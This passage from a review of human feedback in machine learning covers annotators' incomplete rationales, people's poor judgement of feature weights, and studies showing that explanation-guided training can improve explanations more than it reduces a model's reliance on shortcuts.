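When asked for everything, people marked about two and a half times as much of the reviews and three times as much of the trial reports. In the reviews, they marked more passages and longer ones, so part of the increase may be extra words around the same reasons. In the trial reports, the passages were slightly shorter, so the whole increase came from marking more of them. The wording of the request isn't the only possible cause, because the annotators and the sets of documents also differed.

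Being this thorough took time and money. A film review took five minutes on average, compared with roughly one to four minutes when Zaidan's annotators gave a label and some passages. A trial report took a medical professional 31 minutes and cost about $13. Each document in a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles took crowdworkers 21 minutes, so much longer than the researchers had expected that the workers were underpaid.

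People left things out even when they were asked to mark everything. Three crowdworkers marked each Wikipedia document, and on average each marked only 73% of the words that the majority had marked. That figure is inflated, because each person's own marks counted toward the majority.

Carton and colleagues tested human rationales from six datasets and found that they were not necessarily sufficient or comprehensive. With RoBERTa, the most accurate model they used, comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5. In one Wikipedia discussion comment, the annotator marked one personal attack and missed another. The rationale scored 1.0 for sufficiency but 0.001 for comprehensiveness, because the model could make the same prediction from the attack the annotator missed.

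These scores depend on the model as well as the person, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that people left out 60% of the reasons. In another example, the text described a man who "sits" on a couch, and the claim to check was that he was "laying" on it. The annotator marked exactly those two words, but the rationale scored 0.002 for sufficiency because the model had not learned that they conflict. The film reviews had the second-highest comprehensiveness score, though nobody had asked those annotators to find all the evidence.

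Carton and colleagues also deleted marked words at random and measured how quickly the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores fell. In tasks with a single text, such as film reviews, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness quickly, which suggests that many marked words could each support the label alone. An annotator who stops after marking two of them has still justified the label. In tasks that compare a text with a claim or question, pieces of evidence tended to depend on each other, so leaving one out could make the rest useless. In one fact-checking example, the annotator marked an album's release date but not its title.

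Marking too little may also harm a model more than marking too much. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) reports that a model's performance fell quickly as the researchers removed words from human rationales, but stayed high as they added words that nobody had marked.

### Knowing the answer without knowing the reasons

The discussion so far has assumed that annotators know their reasons and give only some of them. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) argues that people who can label correctly may still be unable to explain correctly. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. Tan takes this example from the psychologists Wilson and Keil, who argued that explanation requires more depth than prediction.

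Another reason for doubt, according to Tan, is that people often have to explain a judgement by reporting how their own minds reached it, and psychologists have found such reports to be highly inaccurate. In admissions decisions, for instance, people may use legitimate information to justify a preference that is actually based on race. They can't mark a reason they are unaware of, and they may mark a legitimate one instead.

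Even a valid explanation is incomplete, because nobody starts from axioms and spells out every step. Tan quotes an annotator who had to explain why "men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival" implies that men are attending a festival. The explanation was "The men are attending the festival."

The argument rests on earlier psychology rather than a new experiment, and it applies more strongly to some kinds of feedback than to others. Tan distinguishes marking evidence from explaining how the evidence leads to the label, which demands more. But people can mark evidence for a wrong label. In the study by Zaidan and colleagues, annotator AX marked four passages as reasons for a positive label, while annotator AY, who had the label wrong, marked parts of the same passages as reasons for a negative one. One of the passages began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes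 together".

Tan concludes that researchers should be sceptical about using human explanations to train models, but says that incomplete explanations can still be very useful. Researchers mainly need to know how the explanations are incomplete.

### What an unmarked feature can mean

In the film-review example, the classifier counted "minutes" in a film's favour, and the annotator objected only to the director's name. That silence has at least four possible meanings:

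- The annotator thinks "minutes" is a fair reason (approval).
- They never noticed it (oversight).
- They noticed it but don't know whether it should count (uncertainty).
- They noticed it and were too tired to deal with another word (fatigue).

The person's silence looks the same in all four cases, and only in the first should the weight stay as it is.

Developers still have to interpret the silence, and the two common interpretations are opposites. A loss that ignores unmarked features treats silence as approval, while one that pushes their scores down treats it as rejection. *ER-Test* (2022) describes the assumption behind rejection: annotators mark the words that support the label, and researchers count the rest as unimportant.

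*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) treats an annotator's silence as missing data only when the annotator marked nothing. It includes a word in the rationale if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale for that example marked it. An annotator who marked no words is therefore not counted, while one who marked a single word counts as a vote against every other word.

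Some evidence suggests that words annotators leave unmarked can still matter. Zaidan and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews after removing either the passages annotators had marked or everything else. Both lowered accuracy, but removing the unmarked text lowered it more. Most of the text was unmarked, so this doesn't show that annotators had missed the best reasons. The classifiers may also have learned some shortcuts from the unmarked text.

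Sometimes annotators mark nothing because there is nothing to mark. In the Wikipedia comments, they marked personal attacks, so a comment without marks contained no attack. In other cases the instructions forbid certain marks. DeYoung and colleagues describe e-SNLI, a dataset of paired sentences in which annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. If it did neither, they could mark words only in the second sentence, so an unmarked first sentence doesn't show what they thought of it. *What to Learn, and How* warns that a model can learn to recognise the label from such rules instead of from the words.

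How much we can learn from an omission depends on how thorough the annotator is. Suppose half the features in a chart are bad, and an annotator objects to 20% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. A feature they leave alone then has a 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95), or about 46%, chance of being bad, so we have learned almost nothing from their silence. If the annotator instead objected to 90% of the bad features, the chance would fall to about 10%.

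An annotator's repeated silence about a feature is limited evidence that the feature is good. If the first annotator passes over the same feature in three charts, the chance that it is bad is still 37%. Even that figure assumes the lapses are independent, but someone who doesn't know that a feature is a shortcut will pass over it every time.

Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, built a similar idea into training. Their method looks for settings that make both the labels and the marks likely, by maximising for each review the product

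$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot p_\phi(r\mid x,y,\theta)$$

The first factor is the ordinary classifier, which uses word weights θ to predict the label y from the review x. The second predicts which passages r a person would mark if those weights were right. The parameters φ describe that person's habits, such as how often they mark passages, how long the passages are, and how strongly they favour words that support the label. If the person marks sparingly, the method can attribute a missing mark to their habits and keep the word's weight high.

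This improved accuracy for each annotator they tested, but it requires enough marks from each person to learn their habits. The new annotators in the study each marked 100 reviews. The researchers also suspected that people mark most of the evidence when there is little of it and only the strongest when there is plenty, but they did not include this in their experiments.

### Asking in a way that makes silence informative

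Developers can remove some of this ambiguity before they collect feedback by wording their instructions carefully. Tan compares two sets of instructions for marking up film reviews. Zaidan's annotators had to highlight "the most important words and phrases", while a later team asked for all the words that reflected the sentiment. Under the second instruction, an unmarked word is more likely to be one the annotator rejected. Marking every such word takes longer, though, and the Wikipedia figures suggest that people will still miss a lot.

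Both requests cover only words that support the label. Tan points out that a review often contains both praise and criticism, and the label depends on which outweighs the other. In a negative review that praises the photography, the annotator will leave that praise unmarked, even after weighing it carefully. Asking for evidence on both sides would capture the praise, but the annotator would have to search the text a second time.

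When people correct a chart, the interface can require them to mark every feature "fair", "unfair" or "not sure". This separates approval from uncertainty and makes it harder to overlook a feature. The photograph experiments by Pesenti and colleagues did something similar, but with only one box at a time. In the income study, marking five features for each of 40 customers would have required 200 answers from each person, whereas each person actually left about twelve usable comments. Tired people may also choose "fair" just to get to the next screen.

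Developers can detect fatigue by adding a few questions with obvious answers, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend to check whether crowdworkers are paying attention. Someone who doesn't object to a ridiculous feature has probably stopped reading, so their silence about the others should count for little. However, each of these questions takes time that the person could have spent on a real one.

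Eye tracking could help identify features that a person didn't mention because they never looked at them. Zaidan and colleagues suggested it for a different purpose, collecting rationales without asking people to mark anything. It requires special equipment, and it can't distinguish a feature that someone approved from one that they looked at and didn't understand.

The easiest measure is to publish the exact instructions along with the data, as Tan recommends. Anyone who reuses Zaidan's film reviews can then see that the annotators were allowed to skip things, and that an unmarked passage in a plot summary may be one that nobody read closely.

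## How accurate are people's judgements of how much a feature should count?

An annotator who notices a badly weighted feature still has to say what its weight should be. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni claim in their survey that people, especially lay people, are not good at this, but participants in the income study they cite were not asked for amounts, so the study can't show whether the claim is true.

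*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* also proposes letting people quickly see what a rough correction does to the model, so that they can adjust imprecise feedback. The survey's other source, Miller's review, is likewise about what people mention without being asked. Someone who seldom mentions numbers might still give good ones when asked.

The claim may be true all the same, and other researchers have tested parts of it.

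### Ranking features by importance

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied how people add and remove features. They left out changes to weights because earlier work had found that "people are poor at quantitatively weighting features". For this they cite Cheng and Bernstein's *Flock* (2015), which describes a system in which crowdworkers suggest features and a learning algorithm weights them.

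Cheng and Bernstein tried the system on six tasks, including telling Monet's paintings from Sisley's, spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting which jokes would be popular. They showed workers one example from each class and asked them to guess which was which and describe the difference. Other workers condensed the answers into yes/no questions, such as whether the person in a video shifts their eyes a lot.

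For each task, ten workers then ranked ten of these features by importance. The researchers compared the workers' rankings with how strongly each feature correlated with the correct labels. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau ranged from -0.184 to 0.156. At 0.156, two rankings agree on the order of 26 of the 45 pairs of features. In the joke task, the most predictive feature was repetition, which the workers on average ranked last. The number of workers who had suggested a feature was also an unreliable guide to its importance, with taus between -0.244 and 0.556.

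Cheng and Bernstein therefore measured how well people rank features, while Wu and colleagues cite them for a claim about how well people weight features. The result is still evidence that people's weights are inaccurate, since someone who can't rank features is unlikely to weight them well. However, the five strongest joke features had correlations between 0.09 and 0.21, and a correlation calculated from 200 examples is typically off by about 0.07, so the data barely determine the correct order. Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because the workers' ranking was also no better than 0.156 in a task about the quality of Wikipedia articles, where the five strongest features had correlations between 0.32 and 0.52.

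Workers who judged the examples directly were right 53% to 78% of the time, depending on the task. An algorithm that combined the features workers had suggested was right 61% to 78% of the time, an average of six percentage points higher than the workers who judged directly. Cheng and Bernstein take this as further evidence that people weigh features badly. But the algorithm learned from correctly labelled examples, so it had more information as well as better weights.

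People may find it nearly as hard to recognise that a feature has been given the wrong weight as to supply the right weight themselves. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (2022), participants saw predictions with word-importance scores that were either genuine or altered. They earned a point for agreeing with a prediction when its explanation was genuine or rejecting it when the explanation was altered. They averaged 6.43 points out of 10, where guessing would give 5, and often agreed with predictions that came with randomised explanations. However, they were judging the prediction, so some may have agreed with it despite the importance scores.

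### Do people know their own weights?

Cheng and Bernstein also write that people are poor at weighing evidence, and cite a 1964 paper by Hammond, Hursch and Todd on how clinicians make inferences. That paper belongs to a line of research in which psychologists infer how much weight people give each feature from the judgements they make. They give someone a series of cases described by the same few features, record the person's judgements, and fit a formula that reproduces them. They can then compare the formula's weights with those the person claims to use.

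*Guessing means*, a set of course notes, has a small worked example in which a judge predicts a final mark, f, from two earlier grades, m₁ and m₂. The formula that best reproduces the judge's five predictions is

$$f=1.96\,m_1+6\,m_2+55.3$$

The judge therefore relied on the second grade about three times as heavily as the first. If the judge claimed to weight the two grades equally, that claim would not match the judge's own decisions.

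Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies in which people described their own judgements in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (1971). They concluded that people overestimate how much they rely on minor features and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. A loan officer might claim to weigh six facts about each applicant when two of them account for nearly every decision. People who set a model's weights with sliders might also spread the weight too evenly, but this is an inference, because the people in those studies weren't correcting a model.

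Later work found more evidence of self-insight. In *A Note on the Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Research* (1989), Reilly and Doherty reported that many people could pick out their own weights from a set that also contained other people's. They may have known more about their weights than they could express as numbers. If so, an interface that asks annotators to choose between several ready-made sets of weights could get better answers than one with sliders.

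The inferred weights may also be wrong. If two features nearly always occur together, researchers can't tell from a person's decisions which one the person used, so someone who reports their weights correctly may seem to lack insight.

The course notes also illustrate a reason to infer weights instead of asking for them. The judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.956 with the correct marks, while the formula fitted to those predictions had a correlation of almost 1. The formula applies the judge's weights consistently, so it leaves out the judge's inconsistencies. This teaching example has only five cases and proves nothing about people in general, but it shows how weights that a person never stated can be inferred from their ordinary labels.

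### Why the direction can matter more than the amount

Inaccurate judgements of how much a feature should count may still be useful if predictions don't depend much on the exact weights. Robyn Dawes made this argument in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

A linear model is "proper" if its weights are the ones that best fit the data. Bishop and Trout's *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* describes one that predicts the price of mature red Bordeaux from the age of the vintage and the region's weather. It accounted for 83% of the variance in auction prices and did better than expert tasters. Dawes argued that improper models, whose weights are all equal or come from intuition, also tend to predict better than experts' unaided judgement. In one of his cases, equal weights helped the Denver police choose their bullets. People still had to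 choose the features and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

To see why this can work, suppose the best score gives one feature a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1, with both features measured on the same standard scale. The table shows how strongly scores with other weights correlate with the best one, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Weights used | Features unrelated | Features correlated at 0.5 |
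|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 (best) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 1 (equal) | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 1 and 3 (sizes swapped) | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 3 and -1 (minor feature reversed) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| -3 and 1 (major feature reversed) | -0.80 | -0.84 |

Equal weights do well, especially when the features overlap, because each feature then carries part of the other's information. Reversing the sign of the major feature's weight nearly reverses the score. When the features overlap, swapping the sizes of the two weights does about as much damage as reversing the sign of the minor feature's weight, and it does more when they don't overlap.

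The argument also assumes that every feature in the model belongs there. The right weight for a shortcut is zero, so making the weights equal in size would not fix the film-review classifier. With -1 for "dull" and +1 each for the director's name and "minutes", the negative review would score +1. A modest error in one weight can also push a review across the classifier's cut-off, even if the scores still closely follow those the best weights would give.

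### When people get the direction wrong

Dawes's argument is reassuring only if people know whether a feature should raise or lower the prediction. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, tested whether people know this, using words likely to mislead them. They trained classifiers that give each word a weight on Amazon reviews from five product categories, then looked for words that were surprising predictors of the rating. "Problems" predicted a positive review, because satisfied customers write phrases such as "no more problems". "Fit" predicted a negative review of car products, because people expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't.

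Each of the study's 300 participants judged four such words. For each word, they moved a slider between "very negative" and "very positive", then said whether an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence. The correct answer to the second question was always yes, because the researchers kept only words whose removal made the classifier significantly worse.

Fifty of the participants had no help. They got the direction right 50% of the time, and both the direction and the second question right 25% of the time, the same results that guessing would have produced.

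These figures don't show how often people get directions wrong in general, because the researchers used a language model to select words that would seem misleading or ambiguous. But at least one in ten of the 400 most predictive words in each product category was of this kind, since the researchers drew 40 such words from each set. An annotator who said that "problems" should count against a product would be following common sense but would make the classifier less accurate.

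Another of these words, "minutes", was favourable in reviews of car products, which people could install in minutes, and unfavourable in reviews of pet products, which broke within minutes. An annotator can't tell from the word alone whether it is a shortcut, or whether it should count as favourable or unfavourable.

The other participants received one or two of three kinds of help: a pie chart showing how many of the training reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative, example reviews, or common phrases containing the word. The pie chart improved the answers to both questions. Example reviews alone slowed people down and didn't help them get the direction right. Phrases alone helped with the direction, but their effect on the combined measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). People did best overall when they had the pie chart with either the examples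 or the phrases.

People who saw only the pie chart were no better than the unaided group at describing situations where a reviewer would use the word that way, nor did they find the system more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Qu and colleagues warn that figures alone may lead people to accept that a feature is predictive without understanding why. Participants' average confidence stayed near the middle of the scale whatever help they had, so developers could not have used it to tell which group's answers were more accurate.

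The pie chart can also make the answers less useful as feedback. If a person sees on the chart that most reviews containing "problems" are positive, and then answers "positive", the developers learn only what was already in their training data.

### Separating what people know from what they were shown

When a person sees what a model has learned from its training data before giving feedback, their answer may be partly based on what they saw. A model that treats this answer as independent evidence counts the same data twice and becomes too confident in patterns that may be accidental. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) tried to correct for this in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*.

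In one study, 48 university students and researchers helped a model predict the star ratings of kitchen products. The model had only 500 training reviews for 824 words and phrases, so it needed outside knowledge. For each of 70 keywords, participants moved a slider between 0 and 1 to give the probability that the keyword was relevant to the rating. An answer of 0.9 means the person is fairly sure the word matters. Unlike a weight, it doesn't show how much the word matters or in which direction.

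After three exclusions, 23 people used sliders that started at 0, and 22 used sliders that started at the model's own estimate. For the second group, the researchers assumed that each person began with the estimate on the screen and updated it with their own knowledge according to Bayes' rule. If the screen showed m and the person answered u, that knowledge is the change in the odds:

$$\frac{A}{B}=\frac{u/(1-u)}{m/(1-m)}$$

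Here A is how well the person's knowledge fits with the keyword being relevant, and B is how well it fits with the keyword being irrelevant. A ratio above 1 is evidence for relevance, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. The ratio was calculated for each person, but the average answers for four keywords show how it works.

| Keyword | Model's estimate | Average answer | Ratio A/B |
|---|---|---|---|
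| "best" | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| "recommend" | 0.16 | 0.74 | 14.9 |
| "heavy" | 0.20 | 0.36 | 2.3 |
| "line" | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

For "best", people added almost nothing to what the model had shown them. Treating their 0.90 as new evidence would have raised the model's estimate from 0.89 to about 0.99. For "recommend", people knew something that the model had not learned from 500 reviews, and the correction gives their answer a lot of influence.

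The researchers tested the updated models on 4,649 other reviews. Without feedback, the mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings) was 1.835. With feedback, it fell to 1.749 in the group whose sliders started at 0 and to 1.744 in the other group. The correction lowered the other group's error to 1.705, about 7% below the error without feedback, and improved the predictions for all 22 people. Even the uncorrected answers were more useful than the survey's claim would suggest, although most of the participants were probably not used to expressing such opinions as probabilities.

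The reason the correction worked is less clear. When people saw the model's estimates, their answers correlated with them at 0.46, compared with 0.33 for people who had not seen them. After the correction, the correlation was -0.017. Daee and colleagues take this as a sign that they had removed the influence of the training data. But even people who had seen no estimates partly agreed with the model, presumably because there is good reason to give weight to words like "great". The correction seems to have removed this agreement too, so part of the improvement may have another cause.

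The researchers acknowledge that people don't generally combine information as Bayes' rule requires, and that a slider's starting position can anchor their answers. Anchoring can affect both groups. The average answer for "best" was 0.80 when the slider started at 0 and 0.90 when it started at 0.89, and this experiment can't show which average is closer to what people would have said without a starting position.

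### Asking for a direction, a ranking, a similarity or a number

The psychologist Amos Tversky cites a large body of evidence that people give systematically different answers to logically equivalent questions. The form of a question about features can therefore affect both the answer and the effort of giving it.

One alternative is to ask people which features play similar roles. In *Interactive Prior Elicitation of Feature Similarities for Small Sample Size Prediction* (Afrabandpey, Peltola and Kaski, 2016), people looked at words scattered across a screen and marked pairs as similar or dissimilar in their effect on a product's rating. If someone marks "good" and "excellent" as similar, the model is set to favour similar weights for them, so data about one word also shifts the weight of the other. The person doesn't have to estimate either weight. In this method, a "dissimilar" mark only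 loosens the link between two words, so people can't use it to indicate that "good" and "bad" should have opposite weights.

Ten students tried the scatterplot on two sets of reviews, each with 100 training examples and 300 words. Their feedback significantly reduced prediction error compared with two versions of the model that received none. The scatterplot did somewhat better than a plain list of words, which the students also used, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.73 and 0.56). Most of the benefit came in the first half of the session, after which the students repeated themselves or began to mark irrelevant words.

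| What the person gives | What the studies found | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Qu and colleagues: no better than guessing on words chosen to mislead, better with data on the word | The amount |
| Ranking | Cheng and Bernstein: almost unrelated to the features' correlations with the labels | Direction, and the gaps between features |
| Similarity | Afrabandpey and colleagues: lower prediction error | Direction and amount |
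| Probability of relevance | Daee and colleagues: lower prediction error, and lower still after correction | Direction and amount |
| Weight | None of these studies compared stated weights with the right ones | Nothing |

The results don't show which format is best, because the studies used different tasks and measures. Daee et al. and Afrabandpey et al. both used reviews of kitchen products, but one model had five times as many training examples as the other. The standards also differed, since a ranking fails if it doesn't match the data, while a probability only has to improve a model that is short of data, which even a rough answer can do.

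In the two formats that lowered prediction error, the model still learned the size and direction of each weight from its training data. This suits a model that has too few examples. It is riskier when the problem is that the model relies on a shortcut, because using the shortcut lowers error on the training data, so training will push its weight in the wrong direction.

The survey's claim is about the row for weights. In the study where participants changed weights to make decisions on applications fairer, the researchers measured the fairness of the resulting models but had no correct weights to compare with the participants' choices. Correct weights would be easy to get in an experiment. Researchers could alter known weights in a working model, ask people to restore them, and measure how far their answers were from the original weights.

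### Turning a direction into an amount

Developers can also ask people only whether a feature should count more or less, and use a fixed rule to set the amount. Smith-Renner and colleagues did this with their 20% rule, which gave good results according to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni. People don't have to invent a number under this rule, but a mild objection has the same effect as a strong one.

The effect of a 20% change also depends on the model. Smith-Renner and colleagues used Naive Bayes, a classifier that compares how probable each word is in each class. If the rule raises one of these probabilities by 20% and lowers the other by 20%, one correction changes their ratio by a factor of 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5. A word that was three times as probable in positive reviews as in negative ones would need three corrections to count as negative.

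The film-review classifier gives each word a single weight. Repeatedly cutting the weight of the director's name by 20% brings it closer to zero but never all the way. An annotator who thinks the name should not count at all would have to keep repeating the objection, and one who thinks a word counts towards the wrong class could never reverse its effect by this method.

Developers could try several percentages instead of 20% and keep the one that gives the best predictions on examples set aside for testing them, as they already do for the strength of the penalty in explanation-guided training. If those examples contain the same shortcut as the training data, the comparison will favour the percentage that lets the model keep using it.

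## What happens to a model trained on partial or wrong corrections?

Obviously flawed feedback can still improve a model. Rough guesses about which words matter lowered the error of Daee and colleagues' model, which was trained on only 500 reviews. But the students' suggestions about e-mail made a classifier worse when Stumpf and colleagues enforced them as constraints. The outcome depends on who gives the feedback, how much the model has already learned, and how training uses the feedback.

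### Deleting words from a classifier

Wu and colleagues studied the simplest correction, telling a model whether to use a word. In their first experiment, 100 crowdworkers judged 56 words for a classifier of film reviews. For each word, they saw ten snippets from reviews that used it, along with two scores that supposedly showed how well the classifier would do with and without the word. The researchers had invented the scores, and many defied common sense. For example, the classifier supposedly scored 52 with "amazing" and 94 without it.

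People mostly trusted their own sense of the language. A word's polarity, meaning how strongly positive or negative it sounds, influenced their answers about three times as much as the difference between the scores did (coefficients of 3.46 and 1.06 in the formula fitted to the answers). The scores mattered most for neutral words. People also took longer when a word's polarity and its scores conflicted, so they probably noticed the conflict. Ignoring the scores was often sensible, since they were fake.

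The second experiment used a real classifier and 25 people who had taken a machine-learning course or built models. Each person's classifier was trained on 400 reviews and had about 6,460 features, each a single word or a phrase of two or three words. Participants judged the 56 most informative words one at a time. If they called a word irrelevant, the system deleted it and retrained the classifier before showing the next one. This time the scores on the screen were real and came from another 100 reviews. The researchers kept a further 2,500 reviews hidden as a test set.

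They measured F1, which combines the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct and the share of positive reviews it finds.

| Average F1 | Before the deletions | After the deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 reviews behind the scores on the screen | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| 2,500 held-out reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The deletions seemed to help on the reviews behind the scores but not on the held-out reviews, where Wu and colleagues report no significant change (p = 0.230). They report an interval that includes zero, but their average change of -0.011, with a standard deviation of 0.019 across 25 people, implies a 95% interval of roughly -0.019 to -0.003, which excludes zero. Either way, the deletions did not improve the classifiers on average.

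The researchers blame overfitting, in which a model fits the particular examples used to tune it too closely. The scores on the screen were unreliable. Keeping or deleting a single word appeared to change F1 by 0.04 to 0.05 on average, a lot for one feature out of 6,460. Much of that change was probably chance, because the classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees built partly at random.

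Participants didn't follow the scores closely either. They deleted about 28 words each, and their decisions agreed with the scores on about 30 of the 56 words, compared with about 28 if they had ignored the scores. In the survey afterwards, they rated a word's polarity as much more important than the scores (4.24 against 1.96 out of 5). Their training in machine learning made them more consistent with each other than the crowdworkers were, but they weighed the evidence in much the same way as the crowdworkers.

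Some people did improve their classifiers, but the researchers could not find out how these people differed from the rest. Even in a successful session, F1 went up and down from one word to the next.

The experiment has two limitations. Deleting a word left in place any longer phrases that contained it, so the classifier lost less than the participant intended. The held-out reviews also came from the same collection as the training reviews, so a participant who rightly deleted a director's name could have lowered the test score. The result is good evidence that deleting words doesn't raise accuracy on data like the training set, but it can't show whether the classifiers came to base their predictions on more relevant words and phrases.

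### When the model has little data

People in the experiment stopped after 56 words and might have done better by continuing. Wu and colleagues therefore simulated users who stopped only after rejecting 1,000 changes in a row. Some judged changes by the words' polarity, some by the scores, and some by a mixture of the two that imitated the 25 participants. The simulations covered film reviews, tweets and e-mails, three types of classifier, and several ways of choosing what to change, for a total of 97,200 runs.

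None of the three standards produced a significant change in held-out F1 overall. The simulated users' changes raised F1 slightly with 500 labelled documents (p < 0.001), had no significant effect with 1,000, and lowered it slightly with 5,000 (p < 0.001). Training set size affected the final F1 far more than the simulated users did, so the researchers suggest that people's time may be better spent labelling more documents.

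The simulated users judged each word by a general sentiment dictionary, which lists "Oscar" as neutral even though the word is usually praise in a film review. Real users might have chosen better, at least for words whose meaning depends on the subject.

Classifiers also improved in a pilot simulation with only five training documents, but they remained close to random guessing. When the researchers restricted a classifier so severely that it could barely learn, corrections improved it, but it was still worse than an unrestricted classifier that nobody had corrected.

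The main results in favour of feedback on features also come from small training sets. According to Wu and colleagues, Raghavan and colleagues found that this feedback helped when a model had at most 50 labelled documents. They combined it with active learning, so people labelled documents as well as judging words. Their evaluation did not separate the data that guided the process from the final test data, so it is hard to know how well the gains would carry over to new documents.

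One reason to expect a benefit at this stage is that features are quick to judge. *End-User Feature Labeling* (Wong, Oberst and colleagues, 2011) cites Raghavan's finding that judging a feature took about a fifth of the time needed to label a document. If a model has seen only six documents about space travel, learning that "orbit" belongs to the topic may help it more than a seventh document would.

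### Ideal feedback and feedback from real users

Wong and colleagues noticed that researchers usually tested such methods with an "oracle", a program that picks the best features using all the labelled data. They did this too, then asked people with no knowledge of machine learning to choose features from newsgroup articles about computer hardware, items for sale, medicine and space.

The method classifies a new article by giving more influence to the training articles closest to it. Closeness depends partly on shared words and partly on what people have said about the words. If someone says that "orbit" indicates the space newsgroup, then whenever a new article contains "orbit", the method treats all training articles from that newsgroup as closer, even those that never mention the word. A badly chosen word makes the wrong articles count as closer, but the rest of the text still matters,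 so the mistake doesn't decide the result by itself.

In the oracle tests, the classifier had six training documents and up to ten ideal words per topic. The method matched or beat three competing ways of using the same words on all three text collections. These tests give an optimistic estimate of what feedback can do, because the oracle drew on the whole collection. With words chosen by real people, the method again did better than its competitors, and Wong and colleagues found that it handled poor choices better.

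Wu and colleagues describe a study by Das and colleagues in which the words real users chose were less useful than ideal choices. Some of the algorithms that used these words even did worse than algorithms that ignored them.

The results of the two user studies are less contradictory than they look. In the newsgroup study, participants could give new information to a nearly untrained classifier, which treated their words as evidence to weigh. In the film-review study, participants could only remove features from a classifier that had already learned from 400 reviews, and every removal took full effect. Wu and colleagues themselves suggest that treating feedback as a soft constraint might have made the classifier more tolerant of mistakes.

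### When only the explanation improves

Explanation-guided training also treats feedback as a soft constraint, since it adds a penalty to the loss instead of deleting anything. But the penalty applies to the explanation, which can look better without any change in how the model makes decisions. To check whether the decisions have changed, researchers need test data in which the shortcut no longer works.

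Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, built a test by pasting small pictures of clothes onto photographs. The model had to name the garment. Each training set contained a shortcut that gave the answer away with a known reliability of 50%, 80% or 95%. The shortcut was a coloured square in a corner, the type of scene in the background, or a tint over the whole picture. The feedback was the exact outline of the garment.

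The researchers used that outline in four ways:

- *Sufficiency* also trained the model on pictures that showed only the garment.
- *Uncertainty* covered the garment and trained the model to be unsure.
- *Invariance* penalised any attribution outside the outline.
- *Alignment* trained the attribution to match the outline.

The first two change the pictures that the model learns from, and the last two act on its explanation.

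The methods that acted on the explanation made it look much better, raising the share of the attribution that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the researchers broke the link between the shortcut and the answer, these methods raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency improved the explanations less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. Uncertainty rarely helped.

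Dembinsky and colleagues tested what the models relied on by showing them the garment alone and the shortcut alone. For example, a model that gets 60% right from the garment alone but names the "correct" garment in 90% of cases from the shortcut alone depends more on the shortcut. Sufficiency was the most reliable method for making models depend more on the garment, especially when the shortcut was a square or a highly predictive background. The two methods that acted on the explanation had smaller and less consistent effects.

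The penalties used gradients, and gradient-based explanations improved the most. Explanations from LIME, or from covering parts of the picture, improved by a smaller amount and less consistently. If the model had simply stopped using the shortcut, all of these explanations should have moved towards the garment, so some of the improvement seems to have been specific to the kind of explanation that the training rewarded.

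The researchers used all four methods together to train a model that had learned from pictures in which the square was 95% reliable. Its accuracy without the shortcut rose, it relied more on the garment, and its explanations moved onto the garment. But the explanations became less faithful. Removing the pixels they ranked highest had less effect on the prediction than before, relative to removing the pixels they ranked lowest. Dembinsky and colleagues think the explanations moved towards the garment further than the model's behaviour did. The original explanations were more faithful because they pointed to the square, which the model was using.

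A developer relying on ordinary test data could have chosen the wrong model, because models that relied less on the shortcut often scored lower on new pictures where the shortcut still worked.

Sufficiency was weaker against the tint, because the tint covered the garment as well as the background and so remained after the garment was separated from the background. Annotators can use an outline to show which region matters, but not to show that the model should ignore a colour within it. Even perfectly accurate feedback is incomplete if the annotator has no way to express what is wrong.

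The exact percentages may not carry over to real models. The shortcuts were artificial, and the researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the pictures with random shortcuts. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't do that. Nobody had to find the shortcuts or draw the outlines by hand, so human error can't explain why the explanations improved more than the behaviour.

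### Why a penalty can miss a shortcut

A gradient describes the model only at the exact input where someone measures it. Suppose a model's output depends on a shortcut s through the term s². The gradient with respect to s is 2s, so at s = 0 it is zero, and the penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* on the shortcut is zero too. At s = 0.5 the gradient is 1, so a penalty measured only at s = 0 misses the model's reliance on the shortcut.

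Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by also checking nearby inputs. They replace the earlier penalty with

$$\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\left\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\right\|_2$$

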